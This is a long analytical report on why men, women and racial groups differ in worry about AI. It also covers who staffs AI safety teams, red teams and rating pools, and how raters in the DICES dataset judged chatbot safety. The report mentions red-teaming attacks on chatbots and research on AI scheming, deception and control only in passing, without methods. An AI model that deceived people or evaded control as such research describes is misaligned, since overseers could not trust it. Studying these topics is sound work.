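Results also change when people have to choose between dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked in the same month which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. These results are compatible because many people worry about both.

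People give more favorable answers about AI when a poll asks about it in a more favorable setting. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes a survey about using AI in science and technology, in which 45% agreed that it would make life better for the average person and 35% that it would make life worse. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their own daily lives, and 55% expected more harm than good. Because the questions differ, a gender gap from one survey would not be comparable with a racial gap from the other.

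Leaving out "not sure" answers widens the gender gap in Pew's February survey but narrows the gap between white and Black adults. On AI's effect on society, 15% of women and 12% of men were unsure. Among the rest, 51% of women and 41% of men expected a negative effect, so the gender gap grows from 7 points to 10. On personal effects, 22% of women and 16% of men were unsure, and the gap grows from 6 points to 10. The racial gap shrinks because Black adults were both less negative and more often unsure than white adults. Leaving people out assumes that unsure people would split the same way as the rest of their group, which may be wrong. But a group with unsure members will always look less worried, and also less hopeful, than it would if everyone had to choose.

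Whether opinion differs more by party or by gender can also depend on the cutoff for concern. If we count only people who were "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's March poll, the parties differ by 21 points and men and women by 12. If we add those who were "somewhat concerned," the party gap falls to 11 points and the gender gap rises to 14.

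## Studies of why people differ over AI

Women remain warier of AI than men, even though Pew Research Center found that American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots. Polls rarely show why, because they seldom include questions about possible causes. A few studies have tested whether women dislike uncertainty more, whether they have more to lose at work, and whether views of society and technology shape people's opinions of AI.

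These studies don't all measure the same attitude. *Conditional Values* (2026), which analyzes a question about AI in the World Values Survey, draws on Koenig's 2025 distinction between using AI, handing decisions to it, and thinking it good for society. A woman who uses a chatbot every day may still think society would be better off without chatbots, so an explanation of who uses AI may not explain who fears it.

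### Risk aversion and exposure to job loss

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tested two explanations of the gender gap in a January 2026 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus. According to Caltech, where one of the five works, the polling firm YouGov surveyed an opt-in panel for the study in November 2023. The 3,049 respondents, who lived in the United States and Canada, rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*.

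Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes this as women being about 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits. But the women's average was 11% higher than the men's, which doesn't show how many people held that view. Both averages were slightly below the midpoint of the scale. If answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 points, which would be typical for such a scale, the gap was 0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations, smaller than the gap of about 0.3 in recent American and British surveys.

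To measure risk aversion, the researchers asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of winning $2,000. Both options pay $1,000 on average, so anyone who took the guaranteed money counted as risk-averse. More women than men took it. Men and women who chose the gamble saw similar risk in AI, and the gender gap appeared only among those who took the guaranteed money.

Women don't see more risk in AI simply because more of them are risk-averse. If that were the whole explanation, risk-averse men and risk-averse women would give similar ratings, and they did not. It would also require an implausibly large difference in ratings between risk-averse people and gamblers. If the share choosing the sure money were 15 percentage points higher among women, risk-averse people would have to rate AI more than three points higher than gamblers did for that alone to produce a gap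 of 0.49.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how crude the question is. It puts someone who slightly prefers the sure $1,000 in the same group as someone who would take $300 over the gamble. If the risk-averse women were more risk-averse than the risk-averse men, a finer measure would explain more of the gap. A single choice also can't distinguish a real preference from a guess. *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing* (Petrova, 2026) describes a large study of children in which boys and girls no longer differed in risk-taking once the researchers allowed for guessing and mistakes. Adults may be different, but the result is a reason to be careful with one-question measures.

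The other explanation was risk exposure, a person's likelihood of being harmed by AI, here mainly through losing work. Nobody knows which jobs AI will eliminate, so the researchers used education and occupation as substitutes (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). They assumed that people with more education would adapt more easily, and in further analyses they used estimates of how exposed each job is to automation and AI. Women were more exposed than men on these measures, and Euronews (2026) reports that this was true both of jobs that AI could replace and of jobs in which it could help.

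People with less education saw more risk in AI. But women still saw more risk than men with the same level of education, so differences in education can't account for the gap. Education is also a loose measure of exposure, because graduates differ from other people in ways such as income and familiarity with AI, and because generative AI can do many tasks in graduate jobs.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, another survey, gives a reason to doubt that fear of losing work explains the gap. Among its 1,151 respondents, men were slightly more anxious than women about AI replacing them at work (2.95 against 2.83). Women scored higher on a scale called "technoparanoia" (3.49 against 3.27) and on fear of a machine revolt (3.10 against 2.95). All three differences were small, between about 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The result on jobs conflicts with the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, in which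 far more working women than men worried about their own jobs becoming obsolete.

### An experiment with uncertain job gains

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their predictions and method in advance. Participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers randomly varied the chance that adopting it would bring a net gain in jobs, from 100% down to 30%. Participants then said how strongly they supported adoption.

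When the gain was certain, men and women supported adoption about equally. As the gain became less likely, support fell among both, but faster among women. At a 30% chance of gain, women's support averaged 2.63 out of five and men's 2.98, according to The Brighter Side of News. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty."

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. Participants were randomly assigned the odds they saw, so lower odds of job gains caused support to fall. Everyone in the 30% group saw the same odds, so the gap there can't come from women expecting fewer job gains, provided that participants believed the number. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's terms, this suggests that people differ more in how much weight they give a risk than in how large they think it is.

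But the experiment doesn't isolate aversion to uncertainty. As the chance of a net gain falls from 100% to 30%, the outcome becomes both less certain and worse on average. Women might support adoption less at 30% because they dislike not knowing what will happen, or because they think lost jobs do more harm. To separate these motives, researchers could keep the average outcome the same, for example by comparing a certain gain of 50 jobs with an even chance of gaining 100 or none. This would work like the lottery question, but with jobs instead of money.

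The researchers could not randomly assign gender or risk aversion either, so some other difference between men and women, such as their jobs, could explain why they reacted differently to the same odds.

The gap also closed only under conditions that few people expect. According to *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, people generally expect generative AI to raise company profits, but few expect it to raise wages or hiring. Outside an experiment, many people would therefore not believe a guarantee of job gains.

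When the researchers asked open-ended questions, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits were. They were also 2 to 3 points more likely to be unsure of any benefits or to say there were none. This fits Pew's finding that women and men differ more in how much good they expect from AI than in how much harm. Several causes could explain the pattern, including women using AI less often.

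### Concern and chatbot use in Britain

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) examines whether concern about AI explains why fewer women than men use it. The study analyzed two waves of a British government survey, with 4,225 respondents in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. Overall, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week.

The gap was wider among people who thought AI posed a risk to mental health, the climate or privacy. Stephany and Duszynski suggest that women respond more strongly to harms like these, and that their hesitation is reasonable. The appendix, however, shows that the gap widened for different reasons depending on the concern:

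| Respondents | Women using AI weekly | Men using AI weekly | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15.5% | 20.9% | 5.3 |
| See a risk to mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 |
| See a risk to data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 |
| See a risk to the climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 |
| See a risk to jobs | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 |

The findings on privacy fit their account. Women who worried about privacy used AI less than women in general, while men who worried about it used AI as much as other men. The findings on mental health fit much less well. Women with this concern used AI only slightly less than other women, and most of the extra gender gap exists because men with the concern used it much more than other men. Perhaps heavy users see more of how chatbots affect people. Both men and women who worried about the climate also used AI more than average.

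The size of these gaps is uncertain. The gap for people worried about mental health is 16.8 points in the main text but 19.5 in the appendix, and the gap for people aged 18 to 24 is 13.9 points in the main text but 9.4 in the appendix. The paper's most striking gap, 45.7 points, was among people who worried about mental health and also knew a lot about AI. Stephany and Duszynski compared many combinations of traits, and the largest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate. Some of their groups had as few as 50 people, and in a group that small the gap could easily be off by 25 points.

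They also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict who used AI weekly from each person's education, occupation, knowledge of AI and number of concerns about it. Among adults under 36, concern was the second most useful predictor for women but only the fifth for men. The models were not very accurate. Given one weekly user and one other person, they would pick out the user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The ranking also doesn't show whether worried people used AI less or, like the men worried about mental health, used it more.

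The last part of the study compares the two waves. Because the survey questioned different people each year, Stephany and Duszynski couldn't see whether anyone had changed their mind. They matched each person from 2023 with people from 2024 of the same gender and of similar age, education and occupation. In pairs where the 2024 person was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, they checked whether that person was also more likely to use AI. They did the same for knowledge of AI.

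Among women aged 18 to 35, AI use rose from 14% in 2023 to 34% among their more optimistic matches in 2024. Among men, it rose from 22% to 38%. Only the women's increase was statistically significant, and Stephany and Duszynski conclude that optimism is more closely linked to use among women. But the increases were 20 points for women and 16 for men, a difference too small to support much of a contrast. The contrast was larger when the matches knew more about AI, with use rising from 19% to 46% among men and from 18% to 31% among women.

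Matching removes differences caused by changes in who answered the survey, such as a larger share of middle-class respondents in 2024. It can't show that becoming more optimistic leads people to use AI, since each "change" compares two different people. People may also become optimistic because they use AI and like it. Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge that their results are not causal.

In the United States, the gender gap in chatbot use has not lasted as long as the gender gap in concern, so concern is probably not the main thing keeping women from trying chatbots. It could still affect how often women use them.

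### Worldview and distrust of technology

The most detailed test of worldview predates ChatGPT. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 computing students in April and May 2021. They adapted questions on individualism and egalitarianism from Kahan's scales. They also measured general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism," a distrust of new technology and of its developers' motives.

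Respondents said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, carefully managed, and regulated by the government. The researchers analyzed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once. In this model, personal traits and values affect how much benefit people expect from AI, and all of these affect whether they support its use and regulation. The table shows how much of the variation in each answer the model explained with and without direct effects of the four values:

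| Answer | With values | Without values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| AI should be used | 47% | 46% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

Values seem to matter little to support for using AI only because the model also includes expected benefit, and people who expect AI to be beneficial nearly always want it used. For the other answers, adding values at least doubled the share of variation explained. Worldview seems to have added much less to the explanation of environmental concern in Kahan's 2004 survey, where the share rose from 21% to 27%.

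However, the comparison favors worldview because one of the four values is distrust of technology, which the researchers measured with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable." Someone who agrees with that will probably doubt AI, too. The published figures don't separate the contribution of this distrust from those of individualism and egalitarianism, so worldview in Kahan's sense may have added much less than the comparison suggests.

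O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they are of other technologies, while people who distrusted technology were less supportive. Egalitarians were also more supportive, the reverse of their usual position on technological risks. The researchers suggest that people may have expected automated decisions to weaken unfair hierarchies.

Another possible reason is how the researchers measured these values. In pilot surveys, scales that mixed statements for and against each value were unreliable, so the researchers kept only statements in favor. Respondents who tend to agree with everything would then score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and might also agree that AI is beneficial. There is some sign of this. Individualism and egalitarianism were much more strongly opposed among the students than among the public, but the two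 samples became more alike once the researchers removed inattentive respondents. Doing so made little difference to the main results, so careless answers are probably not the full explanation.

Unexpectedly, more risk-averse people in this survey tended to support AI more, whereas Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found the widest gender gap among risk-averse people, with women seeing more risk. One study measured risk aversion with a choice about money, and the other with questions about risks in everyday life. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also controlled for distrust of technology, which was correlated with risk aversion among the public, so their result compares cautious and less cautious people who distrust technology equally. Some cautious people may support AI because they like the idea of safer cars and earlier diagnoses.

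Men expected more benefit from AI and supported its use more, even in the model that included all four values, so worldview, general risk aversion and distrust of technology do not fully explain the gender gap. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues included race in their model but do not discuss its effect. In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, a survey of US local officials, being white did not significantly predict support for any of nine uses of AI, from facial recognition to military force, while gender predicted support for three. Each comparison involved only about 400 to 450 officials, so the survey could have missed small differences.

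The student results suggest that a worldview's influence can change with knowledge. Egalitarian members of the public were more supportive of autonomous weapons, while egalitarian students were less supportive. The students may have known more about the AI field's campaign against such weapons. However, only about 12% of them worked directly in AI, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

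### Politics since 2021

These relationships may have changed since the survey. In 2021, conservatives were more hesitant about AI, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports the same pattern in several online studies. Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. If egalitarians have also become more worried, the unusual result for egalitarianism may no longer hold.

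Recent research offers only indirect evidence about why people differ over AI, because it mostly concerns regulation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that support for government regulation depended more on political orientation and individualism than on the benefits people expected from AI. Conservatives supported regulation less, even though they also supported AI less. Perceived risk seems to matter more for what people want regulation to achieve. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between hypothetical policies with different features. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a stronger preference for rules that put safety ahead of innovation. People on the left and right differed only modestly over whether governments or companies should do the regulating.

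*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also finds little direct effect of ideology. Support for legal requirements depended mainly on whether people thought existing EU rules were adequate. But politics was more closely tied to these views among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity.

Men and women can perceive different levels of risk and still support regulation equally. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* found that nearly two-thirds of participants in Spain and Germany supported much stricter oversight, with essentially no difference between men and women. Someone who expects great benefits from AI may want strict oversight as much as someone who expects harm.

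### How the explanations compare with those for older hazards

Worldview left most of the gender gap unexplained for environmental hazards, and it doesn't fully explain the gap for AI either. But none of these studies tested Kahan's main claim, which concerns people who are both hierarchical and individualist. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed individualism and egalitarianism separately, so they could not tell whether hierarchical, individualist white men are unusually relaxed about AI, as identity-protective cognition might predict.

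Risk aversion is more prominent in research on AI than it was in research on older hazards. There is some reason to doubt that it explains the gender gap for both. When Kahan and colleagues controlled for thrill-seeking in their 2004 survey, women still saw more environmental risk. But thrill-seeking is different from a preference for sure money over a gamble, and no study has asked the same people to answer the lottery question and rate the risks of nuclear power, chemicals and AI.

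Exposure to job loss resembles the vulnerability that Satterfield and colleagues measured. Vulnerability accounted for about half of the racial gap in their survey, but it does not explain racial differences in views of AI well. Black and Hispanic Americans report more discrimination than white Americans, yet are no more pessimistic about AI. None of the studies here explains why white Americans are more worried than Asian Americans.

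Trust has again received less direct testing. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that concern about AI among US adults was associated with trust in science, experience with chatbots, and whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. As with nuclear power, causation could run in either direction.

All the evidence on worldview, exposure and trust is correlational. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues randomly varied only one possible cause, the odds of job gains. Researchers could test the effect of worldview with an experiment like the one Kahan's group ran on nanotechnology. But most people already have an opinion about AI, so the experiment would probably need to use an unfamiliar application of it.

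## Who works on AI safety teams, red teams and rating pools

The people who do AI safety work differ from the public in several ways, so survey findings about the public may not apply to them. Most AI safety researchers are men, but they seem to worry about AI a good deal more than other men in the field. Red-teamers and preference raters have often been contractors with quite different backgrounds.

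### Safety researchers

Around 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 people who do technical research on alignment, which means making AI models pursue the goals people intend. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that 84% were male, and that men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Most were under 30. Respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and several independent institutes, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. AE Studio found nearly all of them by posting on the websites LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the sample largely leaves out researchers who don't read either.

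Figures from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors, help show where the gender imbalance begins. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the gender of applicants to four cohorts, the last of which began in summer 2026. Women made up 24% of applicants to the first cohort and 31% of applicants to the last. Across all four, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women met the mentors' standard, so most of the imbalance already existed among applicants and selection barely changed it. For summer 2026, the gender figures cover only the 1,373 of about 2,200 applicants who finished their applications and gave a gender.

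Men have made up a larger share of supervisors in AI safety research than of trainees. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had about 12 male mentors for every female mentor, compared with four male fellows for every female fellow.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes AI safety as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the movement's 2024 survey, 69% of those who gave a gender were men and 26% were women, and 75% of those who gave a race were white. Most effective altruists don't work on AI, so these figures describe a community that safety organizations recruit from, not their staff.

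Women's share of the wider AI workforce depends on which jobs count as AI jobs. WomenTech Network, which compiles such estimates, lists women as 34% of US AI professionals on LinkedIn in 2025 but 17% of US doctorate recipients in AI research in 2024. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites an estimate of about 22% for the field. Technical safety teams probably hire mostly from research, where women's share is lower.

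### Red-teamers and preference raters

OpenAI and Anthropic both published demographic figures for such workers in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the judgments of about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey. Half were men, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and about a third were white. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. With so few respondents, one person's answer changes a percentage by about five points.

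*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 US crowdworkers. Of the 115 who completed a demographic survey, slightly more than half were women and about four in five were white. However, about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so these proportions may not reflect who shaped the data.

OpenAI also asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) acknowledges that these experts tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries. It adds that OpenAI's way of finding them probably favored the risks that academics and AI companies already prioritized. Women or nonwhite experts from the same universities and companies might have shared many of those priorities.

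These descriptions cover earlier years, and the people who do this work in 2026 may be quite different. The table lists the figures alongside those for two broader samples, the AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* and Pew's AI experts.

| Group | Year | People counted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | About 2024 | About 125 | 84% | About 9% |
| MATS applicants | 2026 | 1,373 | 67% | 31% |
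| MATS applicants who met the mentors' standard | 2026 | 107 | 71% | 28% |
| Effective altruists | 2024 | 1,916 | 69% | 26% |
| AI researchers | 2025 | 502 | 85% | 10% |
| AI experts in the US | 2024 | 1,013 | 74% | About 21% |
| OpenAI preference raters | 2022 | 19 | 50% | 44% |
| Anthropic red-teamers | 2022 | 115 | 47% | 52% |

In these samples, women's share is lowest among the researchers who help decide what counts as a danger and highest among crowdworkers, who usually follow someone else's instructions. Hiring more women as raters would still leave men making most of the decisions about which dangers to study and what to ask raters.

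### Whose views do AI designers consider?

In their 2024 survey, McClain and colleagues asked how well the people who design AI take different groups' experiences and views into account, which a head count doesn't show. Among AI experts, 75% said designers do this at least somewhat well for men, and 44% said so for women. The figures were 73% for white adults, 50% for Asian adults, 27% for Black adults and 25% for Hispanic adults.

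Half of male experts thought designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of female experts. For men's views, the shares were 73% of male experts and 86% of female experts. The gap between the shares for men's and women's views was 59 percentage points among female experts and 23 among male experts.

The public saw a similar but smaller imbalance, with 42% saying designers consider men's views well and 27% saying so of women's. About four in ten people weren't sure.

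These are opinions about AI designers in general, so they can't show whether safety teams ignore women's concerns. Experts could also be wrong about their colleagues. But the result for Asian adults is a reason not to assume that a group has influence because many of its members work in the field. Asian experts outnumbered white ones in the sample, yet the experts as a whole thought designers took white people's views into account much better than Asian people's. Some experts may have been thinking of managers or customers instead of the engineers around them.

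### Worry as a reason to join

People who think AI is dangerous have more reason than others to work on making it safe. A mostly male safety team could therefore be more worried about AI than the public is, even though men on average worry less than women.

Selection could remove nearly all of the gender gap in worry about AI among people who work on safety. Suppose worry follows a bell curve among both men and women, and women's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher, about the gap in recent surveys. Suppose also that people go into safety work only if they are at least two standard deviations more worried than the average man. About 2.3% of men and 4.5% of women would meet that threshold. Among them, women would be only about 0.04 standard deviations more worried than men on average.

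If worry alone determined who joined the AI safety community, women would also be overrepresented there. Under the same assumptions, an AI field that is 22% women would produce a safety community that is about 36% women. The actual share was about 9% among AE Studio's alignment researchers and 31% among the latest MATS applicants. Other factors, perhaps technical training, personal contacts or the field's reputation, must be keeping women out or leading them elsewhere.

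The survey data fit the idea that safety researchers are unusually worried. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Majorities of both men and women in Pew's public polls think AI is advancing too quickly, but that is a milder view than supporting a pause or dramatic slowdown. Few of the male AI experts Pew surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI. Alignment researchers and AI experts are both mostly men with technical training, so gender can't explain why their views differ so much.

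The alignment researchers also scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, which includes sensitivity to negative emotions. AE Studio describes their attitudes to risk-taking as "fairly tepid." But caution alone may not explain their concern, because risk-averse men in Borwein, Magistro and colleagues' study still saw less risk in AI than risk-averse women did.

AE Studio's survey probably overstates how worried safety researchers are, because it was posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which have hosted warnings about AI for years. Safety researchers who aren't worried about AI have less reason to read those forums or answer a survey posted there.

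Organizations may also select people for their views. MATS (2026) recommends continuing to score applicants on "ToC alignment," apparently meaning how well their theory of change (their account of how their work will reduce risk) fits the program's aims. It also found that a reference from an AI safety organization predicted admission better than any other kind of reference. Both practices could favor people who already share the field's concerns, whatever their gender or race.

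Safety staff at AI developers could be less worried than independent researchers. People who want to halt AI development may refuse to work for a company pursuing it, while those who think careful development is safe enough may take the job. Scientists' views of nuclear risk differed by employer in a similar way. A survey that combines company staff with independent researchers, as AE Studio's did, could hide such a difference.

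### Which harms get attention

A team selected for its fear of catastrophe may still pay little attention to discrimination. Critics often say this has happened in AI safety, and they contrast the field with AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions and loss of privacy.

AI developers' published policies give some support to that criticism. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) describes how these policies set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Nearly all the thresholds concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Most of the policies have no threshold for racial discrimination, such as a model that systematically disadvantages Black applicants for jobs or housing. Silva identifies two exceptions: Nvidia's policy covers "unlawful discrimination at scale," and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

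Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, to see whether research follows the same pattern. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Among the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the 4,226 ethics papers. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

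Silva's category definitions account for part of this contrast. Papers on social bias in language models usually counted as ethics, so most papers about race could not appear among the safety papers. Silva acknowledges the problem but wrongly treats the number of safety papers that mention race as independent of the classification. The 11% figure has a similar weakness, because a reference to catastrophic risk did not by itself count as a mention of harm to people. An abstract about preventing human extinction could therefore be counted as not mentioning harm to people.

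A better test is the language in papers about race, because Silva coded it separately from each paper's category. Only 3 of 254 such papers described racial harm in terms of safety, even though the 254 included research on safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. The rarity of safety language could be as much the choice of researchers who study racial harm as of the safety field.

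In the same data, only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were classified under AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Almost three-quarters were about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking models to find faults, or training them to behave as intended. This work can serve several purposes, since a method for finding out why a model lied could help prevent a catastrophe or detect discrimination. The data therefore don't support a simple division between safety researchers who study catastrophe and ethics researchers who study discrimination. However, conference papers underrepresent work on dangerous capabilities, because developers and institutes publish much of it in their own reports.

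As safety research grew, the number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety research may still have drawn money or political attention away from ethics, which a count of papers can't measure.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences, which they selected using keywords and a language model. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, compared with about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

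Yet 51% of the same authors had published work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. The 83% figure seems to leave out these mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' were within their own field. These percentages give an overall figure of 83.1% only if every author counts as either safety or ethics. The fields are separate on average, but many people who publish regularly don't clearly belong to either. The keywords may overstate this overlap, since a word such as "transparency" can appear in both kinds of research.

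### Does the makeup of the field affect its priorities?

Neither Silva nor Roytburg and Miller recorded authors' gender or race, so their results show what each field studies but not whether different researchers would study something else. Silva argues that AI safety inherited an idea of humanity modeled on wealthy white men, but a division of labor between the two fields could produce the same pattern of papers.

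In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analyzed the priorities of about 1,850 effective altruists. Women and nonbinary people gave higher priority to climate change and mental health than men did. Men wanted to give slightly more resources to causes that concern the long-term future, which in this survey included global catastrophes. Involvement in the movement mattered far more than gender. Highly involved respondents would have given 39% of resources to long-term causes, and less involved respondents 30%. Pedersen and Moss highlight no gender difference in the priority people gave to AI risk.

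Gender and race mattered more in an earlier analysis, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which used surveys from 2022 and 2023. Being male and being white predicted a preference for long-term causes, as did being younger and more involved in effective altruism. The later survey measured priorities differently, so it doesn't show that these differences have shrunk.

Among 719 people who applied to MATS in 2024, men were more interested than women in interpreting models' inner workings, and women were more interested in AI governance and in how AI systems can cooperate. This may reflect training as much as values, because physics and software engineering are heavily male. In AE Studio's survey, women were more likely than men to want alignment research to involve more disciplines, and slightly less likely to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. But the sample included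 only about 12 women, so even a gap of half a standard deviation would usually go undetected.

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry about AI. If safety researchers held the same views, raising the share of women from 10% to 50% would raise the share naming bias from 4.4% to 6%. In a team of 20, about one person would name bias with either share of women. One person can sometimes change what a team studies, but on these figures a manager who wanted more work on discrimination would do better to hire a specialist in it.

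### Mostly male, but often not mostly white

The white male effect may not apply directly to AI workforces, which, like Pew's sample of experts, are often mostly male but not mostly white. Effective altruists are much whiter, so AI safety researchers may be whiter than the rest of the field, but the evidence is limited. MATS also tracked race, but describes the results as hard to interpret because most groups were small and many people in one cohort didn't answer.

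Kahan attributes the white male effect mainly to hierarchical individualists, who in the United States tend to be conservative. About 55% of AE Studio's alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. So a group can be overwhelmingly male and still include hardly any hierarchical individualists.

Nationality also complicates the comparison. Of the 93 AI safety and ethics researchers who took part in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), 91% were in North America or Europe, but some may have grown up elsewhere. An engineer who moved from India to California as an adult may not share the attitudes toward industry and government that American surveys have linked to race.

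Even the direction of any difference is hard to predict. Asian Americans are unusually hopeful about AI, but AI researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than those who had studied in the West.

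## Rating experiments: do raters from different groups judge safety differently?

The makeup of a rating pool matters only if people from different groups rate the same material differently. The most direct test is to record raters' gender, race and age and have them all judge the same chatbot replies or images. If women call more of them unsafe than men do, differences in the material can't be the reason. Developers usually collect only three to five ratings per item, which is too few to be of much use for this test.

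### The DICES dataset

Google researchers built a large dataset for this purpose, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) took its conversations from a collection in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters read each conversation of at most five turns and judged the chatbot's last reply.

One part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in the United States and India. The other part has 350 conversations, but it is better for comparing groups because all 123 of its raters lived in the United States and each judged every conversation. The researchers balanced this pool by race and age, then removed 19 raters for careless work. That left 104 raters, 57 women and 47 men, of whom 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They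 gave 36,400 ratings in total.

The filter for careless raters removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. Giving every conversation the same label counted as one sign of carelessness. A man who sincerely found nothing unsafe would have looked much like one who wasn't reading, so the filter may have slightly narrowed the gap between men and women.

Each verdict combined a rater's answers to 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the verdict "unsafe." A rater who objected only to a product endorsement therefore gave the same verdict as one who thought the reply could get someone killed, so two groups could give different verdicts even if they agreed about which replies were dangerous. Overall, 33% of verdicts were "unsafe," just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure."

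Some disagreement also comes from individual raters being inconsistent. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had raters judge the 990 conversations in two rounds, four months apart, and 19 people took part in both. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, which is trivial given that the average rater gave more than 8,000 answers per round, but one did so 3,199 times. On about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" votes were nearly equal, so a panel of three to five people could easily have reached either verdict.

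### Which raters called more conversations unsafe

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed both parts of the dataset together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. It used multilevel models to estimate the effects of race, gender, age and education. The models also estimate a baseline for each rater, since some people flag more of everything, and for each conversation, since some replies alarm nearly everyone. Without the rater baselines, an analysis would treat one person's 350 ratings as 350 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group.

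The table shows results from their simplest model with demographics, which includes no combinations of traits. A ratio above 1 means the first group called more conversations unsafe.

| Comparison | Reported ratio (95% interval) | Gap in standard deviations (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and white raters | 3.08 (2.17 to 4.39) | 1.2 |
| Indigenous and white raters | 2.27 (1.24 to 4.23) | 0.9 |
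| Latino and white raters | 1.28 (0.89 to 1.86) | 0.3 |
| Black and white raters | 1.14 (0.78 to 1.70) | 0.1 |
| East Asian and white raters | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77) | −0.7 |
| Women and men | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.59) | 0.2 |

Homan and colleagues call these ratios odds ratios, but they fitted a probit model, whose coefficients don't convert to odds in that way. A ratio of 3.08 therefore doesn't mean three times the odds. The last column instead compares each gap with how much raters of the same background vary in how readily they flag conversations in general.

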